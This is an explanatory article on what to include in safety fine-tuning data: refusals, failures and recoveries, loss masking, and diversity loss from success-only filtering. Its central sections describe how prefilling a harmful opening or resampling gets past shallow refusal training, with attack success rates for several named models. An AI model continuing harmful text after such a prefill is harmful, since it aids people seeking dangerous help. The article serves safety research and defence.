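# What to Put in Safety Fine-Tuning Data: Refusals, Failures and Recoveries

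## What is safety fine-tuning data, and what choices go into it?

Safety fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on examples or rewards meant to make it respond safely. It follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to continue text from the web and other large collections. A pretrained model does not reliably act as an assistant. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. It may also comply with a request for help with a crime.

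The safety data is usually a small part of a larger fine-tuning set. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) define the whole set as a union of ordinary instructions with their answers and harmful prompts with safe refusals. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that a few hundred safety examples can change how a model behaves. Because there are so few, the content of each one matters. Developers can keep only examples of good behaviour, or they can also keep examples in which the model starts to go wrong and recovers, or goes wrong and stays wrong. What the model learns from each kind of example depends on how the training procedure treats each token.

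### Three ways to train on a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. To produce a response, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each token the model writes therefore becomes part of the input for the next, as *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains. A prefill is text that somebody else places at the start of the model's response or reasoning. It also becomes part of the input, and the model has to continue from it as though the words were its own.

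Supervised fine-tuning trains by imitation. Each record holds a request $x$ and a target response $y$ made of $n$ tokens, and the optimiser adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. If the model already gives a target token probability 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If the model gives it probability 0.01, it adds about 4.6. Training therefore has the strongest effect where the target is most unlike what the model would have written. The formula doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones, so training on a harmful answer makes that answer more likely. Chaudhari and colleagues call this kind of training the behaviourist approach, because it copies desirable behaviour without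 stating what makes it desirable.

Preference training does use that distinction. Its records are pairs of responses to one request, a chosen one $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, and training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The most prominent method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy from before this stage, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how far training has moved the probability of a response $y$. The loss for a pair, which Lambert derives step by step, then comes to

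$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model stays to the old. The loss falls as the gap between the two movements grows. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response is falling faster.

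In reinforcement learning there is no target text. The model writes its own response, a grader (often a second model trained on human preferences) gives it a reward, and the optimiser moves the weights in proportion to

$$\Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\Psi_t$ says how good the outcome was. A positive value makes the token more likely and a negative value makes it less likely. Apart from that multiplier, and the fact that the model wrote the text, this is the same push that supervised fine-tuning applies to its targets. Lambert adds a detail that matters for recoveries. Several common algorithms give every token in a response the same score, whereas others learn a separate estimate for each position. Under a single shared score, a response that opens badly, turns round and earns a good reward gets credit for its bad opening too.

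On-policy data is text generated by the model being trained, while off-policy data comes from another model or a person. Lambert observes that researchers working on preference training use "on-policy" more loosely, to include responses sampled from the checkpoint at which that stage began.

### One request, written out four ways

Bianchi and colleagues' training data pairs the request "How do I break into a house?" with a response from GPT-3.5-turbo that cites the law and offers help with something legal instead. The response is off-policy for the LLaMA models they trained because a different model wrote it. The records below use the same request with invented responses.

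| Record | Text the model reads, outside the loss | Text inside the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal example | The request | "I can't help with getting into someone else's home. If you're locked out of your own, a locksmith can help." |
| Failure example | The request | "Sure, here is how to get in without anyone noticing. Start by…", and so on to the end |
| Recovery example | The request, then "Sure, here is how to get in without anyone noticing. Start by" | "…no, I should stop there. I can't help with getting into someone else's home." |
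| Preference pair | The request | The refusal as the chosen response, and the failure as the rejected one |

The refusal example and the failure example both consist of a request followed by a response. Supervised fine-tuning makes the given response more probable, so a collection of failures is dangerous to imitate. Bianchi and colleagues discuss a well-known public set of red-teaming conversations, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model. The responses came from models without safety training. The set mixes safe and unsafe replies and often contains no refusal, and Anthropic, which released it, advises against tuning dialogue models on it.

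Sorting real responses into these kinds also takes judgement. In a related Anthropic dataset, a person asks whether morning or night is the better time to rob a convenience store, and the assistant replies that it isn't familiar with the subject. The reply doesn't help the person plan a robbery, but it doesn't clearly refuse to help either.

The recovery example needs more care, because its response has two parts that ought to receive different treatment. Call the unsafe opening $h$ and the refusal that follows it $r$. If the whole response enters the loss, the log probability splits as

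$$\log \pi_\theta(h, r \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(h \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h).$$

Raising $\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h)$ makes the model more likely to recover after a bad start, which is the purpose of the record, but raising $\log \pi_\theta(h \mid x)$ also makes a bad start more likely. Training on a naive recovery example therefore includes training on the short failure example within it.

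### Loss masking

The usual remedy is loss masking: leaving chosen tokens in the context but out of the training loss, so that the model reads them without learning to write them. Each token gets a switch $m_t$ that is either 1 or 0, and the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to a model that gives an answer, criticises it and revises it. When the initial answer is wrong, its tokens get a 0, but they stay in the context while the model learns to write the critique and the revision. In the burglary record, the words from "Sure" to "Start by" get a 0 and the refusal gets a 1.

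A loss mask is easy to confuse with an attention mask, which hides tokens from the model. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains agents to solve physics problems with tools, applies a loss mask to the tools' replies, so they stay in the model's input but the model isn't trained to predict them. It also divides each record's total loss by the number of unmasked tokens in that record, so a short refusal after a long masked opening counts as much as a long answer. Under a plain sum, the refusal would count for less.

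People mask tokens either because the model didn't write them or because their quality is too poor to train on. Trainers routinely mask the user's request for the first reason, since the model's job is to answer requests rather than predict them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) extends this principle to agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. It recommends training on the tokens the model chose, such as its reasoning and tool calls, and masking whatever the environment returned. In a recovery example, the model may well have chosen the unsafe opening, so this rule would wrongly train on it. The reason to mask that opening is its poor quality.

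Masking for quality requires locating the bad part, which a program can often do for software agents. *SWE-Lego* (2026) searches the terminal output for error messages and masks the step that caused each one, unless the error came from reproducing a bug or running tests, where error messages are part of the work. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) flags each step of a self-corrected run and drops the loss on steps marked as errors, so that the model doesn't learn them. A harmful answer produces no error message, so a person or another model has to decide where the unsafe text begins and ends. A misplaced boundary either trains the model on some of the harm or leaves out some of the recovery.

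The same problem arises less obviously in conversations with several exchanges. Suppose the assistant gives burglary advice, the user objects, and the assistant withdraws it. Lambert describes two common conventions for such data. One trains the model only on the assistant's final message, here the withdrawal. The other masks the user's messages and trains the model on everything the assistant said, including the advice. A setting in the training code can therefore determine whether a dataset of recoveries also trains the model on failures.

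### What to do with a bad sample

A common way to build training data is to sample many responses from a model, so data makers often encounter unsafe ones. Suppose one of the samples is the burglary failure above.

The simplest way to handle a failed response is to discard it. Success-only filtering, also called rejection sampling fine-tuning, draws several responses to each request and trains only on those that a judge accepts. If the judge rejects every response to a request, the request drops out of the data as well.

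Replacing the failure avoids that loss. A person or a stronger model writes an acceptable response, and the request stays in the set, paired with a refusal. The failed response can still help generate training data. In *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which concerns agents that analyse satellite and aerial images, the language model Qwen3-32B writes a hint based on an analysis of failed runs. The same model then acts as the teacher, generating training runs with the hint in its starting context.

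A data maker can also keep the sample as a labelled negative, either as the rejected half of a preference pair or as a response with a low reward. This trains the model directly against the failure. In a preference pair, how precisely it does so depends on the chosen response. If the chosen response refuses from the first word, the pair mostly trains how the model begins. Alternatively, both responses can open with "Sure, here is how to get in" and only the chosen one then refuses. The shared tokens have the same probability in both responses, so they cancel in the DPO loss, and the pair trains only how the model continues after that opening.

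Or one can keep the beginning and add a recovery. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, start from triplets of a harmful request $x$, a harmful response $h$ and a refusal $r$. They cut the harmful response after its first $k$ tokens and train on

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}),$$

which leaves the harmful tokens in the context and outside the loss. Setting $k$ to zero gives back an ordinary refusal example, so the refusal example is really a special case of the recovery example. The joined text is often incoherent, since the refusal can break in halfway through a sentence, and Qi and colleagues say as much. They don't treat it as a flaw, because they want records of situations that neither human writers nor the model itself would normally produce.

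Whether the policy is to discard or to replace, the model never trains on a context in which it has already said something unsafe.

### Filters that judge the ending and filters that judge every step

The instruction "keep only the successes" doesn't specify what the judge looks at. A filter on endings checks only whether the response or run finished acceptably, so the burglary recovery passes because it ends with a refusal. A filter on every step would reject the same example for its opening words. Two teams could therefore both report that they trained only on successful examples, though one dataset might be full of recoveries and the other contain none.

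*RS-Claw-Evolution* uses both kinds of data for its image agents. One set contains only runs that people have verified as free of errors, and the other contains runs in which the agent explores wrongly, gets feedback from its environment and corrects its strategy. Research on reward models makes a similar distinction between judging outcomes and judging process. Lambert points out that step labels usually record whether a step is correct, rather than whether the solution is on the right path. A wrong step is therefore still marked wrong when the agent later recovers. A filter that scores each run by its lowest step label removes every recovered run, while one that uses the average may keep some.

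Filtering responses by how they end suits mathematics, where an early mistake does the reader no harm if the final answer is right. It suits safety less well, because a response that gives four steps of a burglary and then apologises would pass the filter, even though the reader could still use those steps.

### Two measures of the result

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial test prompts that draw a harmful response, so lower is safer. The attack may be a prefill, a string of characters appended to the request, or another way of getting the model not to refuse as it usually would. Qi and colleagues use the term only for tests under attack and call the result a harmfulness rate when the harmful request is sent without one, though many writers use one name for both. The rate also depends on who judges what counts as harmful. Qi and colleagues use GPT-4 as the judge, on a benchmark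 of 330 requests across 11 categories of harm. Recovered responses are harder to judge because the text before the recovery has to be weighed against the refusal after it.

Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Lu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a computer program. A model might also refuse someone who asks how to break into the housing market. Researchers measure over-refusal as the share of such harmless prompts that a model refuses, often using the 250 hand-written ones in XSTest. Some papers report the opposites of these measures, a defence success rate and a compliance rate, for which higher is better.

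Neither number means much alone, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Refusals are also harder to count when a model starts to comply and then recovers. On one of their tests, Bianchi and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it begins with an apology or a "No". This is quick and works well enough for models that refuse at the start, but a response that begins with "Sure" and refuses in the second sentence would count as compliance.

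## What does a model learn from refusals alone?

Suppose a developer trains a model only on refusal examples, in which every response refuses from the first token. The model could fit this data by learning to recognise harmful requests and decline them at any point in a response. It could also fit the data by learning only to open with "I can't" when a request looks harmful. Qi and colleagues call this narrower outcome shallow safety alignment, meaning safety training that changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens it writes.

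### How a low harmfulness rate can hide an unsafe continuation

Let $h$ be a harmful response, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ everything after that. The probability of the whole response is a product of two factors:

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can make this product small by shrinking either factor. Qi and colleagues give the extreme case in which the first factor is 0 and the second is 1. The product is 0, so the model never produces $h$ on its own. But if the response starts with $h_1$ for any reason, the model is certain to produce the rest of the harmful response.

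In a less extreme example with invented numbers, a model before safety training opens its answer to the burglary request with "Sure" 80% of the time, and after that opening it gives usable instructions 90% of the time. It therefore gives harmful answers to 72% of such requests. If training cuts the chance of "Sure" to 0.1%, the harmful share falls to 0.09%, even though the model still gives usable instructions 90% of the time after "Sure". A test that only sends the request will measure a harmful share of 0.09%, while a test that prefills "Sure" will measure 90%.

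### The evidence from Llama-2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing the base and safety-trained chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. On their benchmark of 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

They then prefilled stock openings like these in the base models, which have had no safety training, and measured how often the completed responses were harmful.

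| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B, harmful responses | Gemma-7B, harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

Without any prefill, the chat models gave harmful responses 0% and 2.1% of the time. Prefilling a base model's response with the first five words of a refusal therefore closed nearly the whole gap between the base and chat models. A refusal seldom turns into instructions in ordinary text, so a base model has already learned from pretraining how to finish one, and safety training only has to teach it to start one.

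That establishes that a shortcut exists. To find out whether the chat models had taken it, Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to the same 330 requests from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo. At each position $k$ they compared what the chat model and the base model would write next, given the same harmful text so far:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\big).$$

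This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models' probabilities match for every possible next token, and it grows as they diverge. In both model families, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

When Qi and colleagues prefilled the Llama chat model with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate was 42.1%. It rose to 51.5% with 10 tokens and 57.0% with 40, so the first few tokens had most of the effect. It's hard to say how much safety training contributed to the 43% of attacks that still failed, because the base model gave harmful responses to only 68.6% of requests with no prefill. An attacker doesn't have to write the harmful opening. Repeated sampling under varied settings, which sometimes misses the stock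 refusal by chance, had a success rate of 54.9%.

### Why ordinary training leaves the gap open

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy demonstrations, and a person who writes a demonstration for the burglary request won't begin with burglary instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and could in principle begin with harmful instructions, but Qi and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to open with refusals almost never does. If it writes "Sure" once in a thousand samples, only that sample can be penalized for what comes next, and such samples become rarer as training succeeds. Qi and colleagues note a connection with exploration in reinforcement learning, where a learner gets no feedback on actions it never tries.

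Preference training does show the model harmful text, as the rejected response in each pair, but the two responses usually differ from the first word. *Shallow Preference Signals* reports that the signal distinguishing the preferred response is often concentrated in its early tokens. The DPO loss depends only on the total gap between the two responses, so a large drop in the probability of the rejected response's first token can lower the loss as much as many smaller drops on later tokens.

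In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in standard safety data, where "Sorry" and "I cannot" appear within the first few tokens of the response and hardly ever later. They call this refusal position bias. To see whether models learn it, they ran 800 queries from six attack tasks and counted where refusals began. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct refused within the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice. The 70B version refused within the first five tokens 441 times and also only twice later. Roughly 320 of the smaller model's responses contained no refusal, and some of those must have been harmful, so it had plenty of chances to refuse partway through.

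Yuan and colleagues also point out that a model that always decides at the first token whether to refuse can base that decision only on the request. Some requests hide their purpose, for instance inside a programming task, and the harm becomes clear only as the model writes its answer. A model with this bias has not learned to refuse at that point.

### Does the mathematics require it?

Several later papers argue that shallow safety follows from how gradients work. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on a target token's raw score (its logit) is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Once a response has begun "I can't help with", the base model already gives high probability to something like the rest, so the gradient is small.

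Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that beyond some position the base model gives every next token of the training response a probability above $1-\epsilon$. If $C$ bounds the gradient of the logits, then at the start of training the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those later positions is less than

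$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}.$$

Lyu and colleagues show that later positions in the response then contribute little to the gradient under either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Training mostly changes the opening, and the continuation stays close to what the base model would produce.

The assumption is much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. On 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B became more confident after the first few tokens. But the paper discusses typical probabilities of around 0.5 and presents the result as a soft version of the assumption. It reasonably adds that 0.5 is high when many wordings would do. However, setting $\epsilon = 0.5$ in the bound gives $C$, which is no reduction. The measurement supports a weaker push on later tokens, but the theorem's near-zero push remains an idealisation.

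*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes a different mechanism, in which the sequential loss itself produces stronger gradients on early tokens, whatever the training method. The paper's reasoning is that early tokens have shorter chains of dependence and every later prediction builds on them. That can't be the whole explanation, because it would make all fine-tuning shallow, not just safety training.

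Young (2026) makes the strongest claim, proving in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that gradient-based alignment concentrates on the positions that decide whether a response is harmful and vanishes beyond them. If this is right, the first token matters only because refusal data puts the decision there, and a response format that puts the decision elsewhere should move the effect. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports a very similar pattern in models trained to write an assessment before committing to a decision. The divergence between the trained and untrained models spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.

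*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence from the base model throughout both the reasoning and the answer. But as Qi and colleagues warn, KL divergence measures how far two models differ, not whether the change made the model safer. Showing that safety training has a deep effect also requires a behavioural test, such as a prefill.

### Newer models still depend on the opening

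In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) ran the prefill test on newer models than Llama-2 and Gemma-7B, with far longer prefills. They took harmful answers averaging over 3,500 tokens from a deliberately misaligned model, used the opening of each as a prefill, and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, a 25-token prefill cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%, even for OpenAI's gpt-oss models from 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, also from 2025, refused more often after short prefills, but its refusal rate fell below 25% with a 100-token prefill.

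These refusal rates come from a keyword search, which would count a response that drifted into harmless text as a failure to refuse, so subtracting them from 100% doesn't give the attack success rate. The test shows that dependence on the opening persisted into 2025, but it doesn't show that refusal-only data caused it, because developers generally don't publish their safety data.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models still represented the harm internally but failed to act on it. Chat models mark the start of each assistant turn with a header, a short run of formatting tokens. They inserted this header partway through a response and read the hidden states (the internal values a model computes at each token) at that point. A linear classifier on those values separated harmful conversations from benign ones with over 99.5% accuracy. The same kind of classifier was consistently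 less accurate on the hidden states at the last token the model had written.

A classifier can pick up information that a model never uses, so results on the model's behaviour are more informative. After a 500-token harmful prefill, Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests. Inserting the header again raised this to 90.8%, and raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95% at the same depth. The header triggered refusals on at most 0.6% of questions in each of seven ordinary benchmarks, so it didn't simply make Gemma refuse everything.

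Hundreds of tokens into a harmful response, the model therefore had the information it needed to refuse, but it used that information only when the text looked like the start of a new turn. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training in which refusals repeatedly follow the header. This behavior would be hard to explain if these models had simply learned to refuse harmful content wherever it occurs.

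### Must refusal-only data produce shallow safety?

Training on a refusal example raises $\pi_\theta(r \mid x)$, the probability of refusal $r$ given prompt $x$, but the example doesn't specify what should follow a harmful opening. A shallow model, which refuses only at the start of a response, could therefore fit the dataset as well as a deep one, which can also recover after a harmful opening. The gradient arguments give reasons to expect the shallow model, because it is closer to the base model. But a model uses the same weights at every position, so an update that makes refusal more likely at the first token also changes predictions at other positions. A result about the gradient at each position doesn't determine how far this effect extends.

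The nearest thing to a test with known training data is a baseline in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. They gave the base LLaMA3-70B model standard fine-tuning on general instructions and on harmful requests paired with safe responses. Six attacks had an average success rate of 70.6%, and one that recasts the request as text to complete reached 95.0%. The model's safety was clearly fragile, but some of these attacks disguise the request as well as avoiding the usual opening, so the figures don't isolate the effect of depth.

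Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, provide the best evidence that depth can vary while the data stays the same. They removed the built-in safety behaviour from LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, then trained each model on one set of preference pairs with the DPO loss. The control runs shuffled the pairs and kept a single reference model. The staged runs moved from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages, and after each stage the current model became the new reference. A pair counted as easy if the untrained model's own response resembled the safe answer more than the unsafe one. The control and staged runs had the same number of training steps on two of the three models.

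To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues computed how far training had lowered the probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses:

$$\delta_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{before}}(h_t \mid x, h_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{after}}(h_t \mid x, h_{<t})}.$$

Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 under standard DPO and 9.0 under staged training. These are natural logarithms, so standard DPO made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, while staged training made it about 8,000 times less likely. The success rate of prefill attacks also fell, from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B, from 41.6% to 29.1% on LLaMA-3-8B and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi-1.5-9B, with over-refusal at or near zero.

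There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Suppression over the whole response rose about threefold, slightly more than the 2.7-fold rise at positions 20 to 100, so staging seems to have strengthened the effect throughout the response rather than moving it deeper. This may be because each new reference model let training move the model further from its starting point. More importantly, the data weren't only refusals. Every pair contained an unsafe response, and the DPO loss covers each token of that response with the preceding harmful text as context, so the model trained on the situations that refusal examples leave out.

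The same pairs and the same loss can thus produce quite different depths of safety, which is evidence against treating shallowness as a fixed property of a dataset. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that training on refusals alone permits shallow safety and ordinary training will probably produce it. To show that refusal-only data makes shallow safety unavoidable, someone would have to keep the dataset fixed, vary the training procedure and find that prefills still succeed every time. Qi and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues took a more direct approach by adding recovery examples, which supply the contexts that refusals leave out.

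## How does keeping only successes narrow what a model learns?

A model's own samples include some of the contexts that refusal examples leave out, but keeping only successes can remove those contexts from the training data. It also makes the responses less varied, because some acceptable ones pass the judge more often than others. A model may lose little when its refusals become more alike, but it gets no guidance from its training data on situations that the data leaves out.

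### How filtering shifts the mix of responses

Suppose a model gives a curt refusal to the burglary request 50% of the time, an explained refusal that suggests a locksmith 30% of the time, and partial help 20% of the time. A judge passes 90% of the curt refusals, 60% of the explained ones (it sometimes mistakes talk of locks for advice) and 30% of the partial help. These numbers are invented. If $\mu(y \mid x)$ is the chance that the model samples response $y$, and $a(y)$ is the chance that $y$ passes, then the share of $y$ in the filtered data is

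$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\,a(y)}{\sum_{y'} \mu(y' \mid x)\,a(y')}.$$

The three products are 0.45, 0.18 and 0.06, which add up to 0.69. Dividing each by 0.69 gives shares of about 65%, 26% and 9%. A model that fits the filtered data perfectly will respond in those proportions, and a second round of sampling and filtering starts from them.

| Response | Chance of passing | At the start | After one round | After two rounds | After five rounds |
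|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 90% | 50% | 65% | 76% | 93% |
| Explained refusal | 60% | 30% | 26% | 20% | 7% |
| Partial help | 30% | 20% | 9% | 3% | 0.2% |

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) give the general form of this result in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. They show that if the trainer removes every response with a negative reward, supervised fine-tuning on the rest fits the sampling distribution reweighted by reward. They add that training without negative examples encourages the model to stay close to the distribution that produced the samples, which limits how far it can improve before the trainer has to sample again.

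The filter is meant to reduce partial help, and it does, but as a side effect it also shifts the balance between the two kinds of refusal. Curt refusals start out 1.67 times as common as explained ones. Each round multiplies that ratio by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so after two rounds they are 3.75 times as common. If the judge passed both kinds at the same rate, the ratio would not change. So with unlimited samples, a filter narrows the range of acceptable responses only to the extent that the judge passes some of them at higher rates than others.

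Keeping only the best response to each request is a stricter rule, and it narrows them much faster. Suppose the judge always ranks a curt refusal above an explained one and an explained one above partial help, and the trainer draws four samples per request. The kept response is a curt refusal unless none of the four samples is one, which happens with probability $0.5^4$, or about 6%. After one round, about 94% of the data is therefore curt refusals, slightly more than after five rounds of the ordinary filter.

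### Acceptable responses that the sampler misses

Even a judge with no preferences can narrow the data if it sees too few samples. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, analyse this in a simplified model of reinforcement learning. They sample responses from a base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and give an estimated reward $\hat r$ of 1 to each correct response in the sample. Everything else gets 0, including correct responses that the sample happened to miss. Training then maximises reward minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The solution is

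$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(y)/\beta\big).$$

Gai and colleagues prove that when two responses are both correct, the one the base model favours is at least as likely to gain probability as the other. They call this selection bias. A response can earn a reward only if the model samples it. With four samples, a style of refusal that the model uses half the time has a 94% chance of appearing at least once, while one it uses 5% of the time has a 19% chance.

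Their other result, which they call reinforcement bias, covers the case in which every correct response is rewarded. Each one then gains probability in proportion to what it started with, so the correct responses keep the same relative shares. The normalised variance among them, which Gai and colleagues use to measure diversity, doesn't change either. It's therefore hard to see how reinforcement bias could reduce variety on its own, though Gai and colleagues treat it as a further cause. In this setting the narrowing comes from the responses that the sampler missed, and drawing more samples per request should reduce it.

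In *MusaCoder*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. Starting from a fine-tuned checkpoint, they sampled several programs for each task, tested them, and trained only on the best one that passed. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell to about a tenth of the checkpoint's. They considered this harmful because the next stage was reinforcement learning, and a model that writes the same few templates has little to explore.

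To counter the collapse, they grouped the passing programs by structure, took representatives from each group until they had four to eight per task, and picked one at random in each pass through the data. They say this slowed the loss of entropy while still improving correctness. The one-tenth figure comes from what they call preliminary experiments, so it is better evidence that the collapse can happen than of how large it usually is.

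### How much of the lost variety was error?

A model that stops making mistakes will also give less varied answers, so a fall in diversity isn't necessarily a loss. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers. They studied 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released the result of each training stage. For each prompt they drew 16 responses and measured how much the responses differed in meaning, using the average distance between numerical representations of the text. On tasks with checkable answers, they repeated the measurement on the correct responses alone, where any fall in diversity can't come from the removal of errors.

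| Task | Share of the fall that remains among correct responses |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following formatting instructions) | 83.4% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

Nearly all of the variety lost on HumanEval consisted of wrong answers, while most of the variety lost on IFEval was among correct ones. In the invented example, the fall in partial help is a loss of wrong answers, and the drift towards curt refusals is a loss of variety among correct ones.

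These figures describe all of post-training, not the effect of a filter. The Think branch began with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, and that stage alone removed 62% of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks. The Instruct branch drew on more sources and was 38% less diverse than the base model after its own supervised stage, even though it started from the Think checkpoint. The two branches ended with similar diversity, at 38% and 34% of the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when and how sharply diversity falls, but not its final level. Because the branches differ in several ways, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature of the data.

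A third branch is closer to success-only filtering, because its models learned from rewards on their own samples, with no teacher's text. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but this may be because training changed them so little. Their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was between about 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Within this branch, the models trained with pass-or-fail rewards for code kept less diversity (88%) than the one rewarded for following instructions (99%).

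### Can more data restore the variety?

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. They measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match:

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)^2.$$

The inverse, $1/C$, acts as an effective number of responses. In the burglary example $C$ rises from 0.38 to 0.50 after one round of filtering and 0.62 after two, so the effective number of responses falls from 2.6 to 2.0 and then 1.6. For a model $q$ trained on data from a target distribution $p$, Skobelev and colleagues prove that

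$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

The KL divergence on the right shrinks as the model learns the target better, so the model's variety must approach the target's. The bound is loose in practice, since a divergence of 0.01 still allows a gap of 0.1, but a model that has learned its target almost perfectly cannot give far less varied answers than the target.

Their experiments fit this account. They fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before training, the typical answers of three of the models matched each other 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as those of human respondents. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Small datasets could make answers less varied. On one survey, the match rate of the model that had started closest to the human level rose to 2.22 times that level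 before coming back down. This suggests that a small set of filtered safety examples could remove some variety from a model's answers simply because the set is small.

The theorem doesn't solve the problem of a narrow dataset, though, because its guarantee is relative to the target, which is the filtered distribution when only successes are kept. In the burglary example, unlimited filtered data would bring the model to the filtered collision probability of 0.50, which is 1.3 times the original 0.38. Limited data can make a model less varied than its training data, but filtering makes the training data itself less varied, and adding more data filtered the same way can't restore the lost variety.

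One of Skobelev and colleagues' own experiments shows that success-only data needn't be narrow. They trained the same four models only on accepted programs that people had submitted to coding problems. All four moved towards the data's level of variety, so the two that had started below it became more varied and the two that had started above it became less varied. The obvious difference from the kernel experiment is that many people wrote these programs, whereas Cheng and colleagues kept one of the model's own programs per task.

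Skobelev and colleagues limit their claim to supervised fine-tuning. They say that no amount of preference data removes the losses caused by the preference training objective itself.

### Situations that the filter removes

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step, independently, over a run of 20 steps. About 67% of runs ($0.98^{20}$) will have no mistakes, and about 33% will have at least one. A filter that checks every step removes all the runs with mistakes, which leaves no examples of what to do after one. If the filter checks only how runs end, and half of the runs with mistakes end acceptably, about one in five of the runs it keeps will contain a recovery.

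Training on clean data alone would be enough only if it made the model perfect. If it instead cuts the slip rate from 2% to 0.5% per step, about 10% of 20-step runs and 63% of 200-step runs will still contain a slip. Each slip puts the model in a situation that its fine-tuning never covered.

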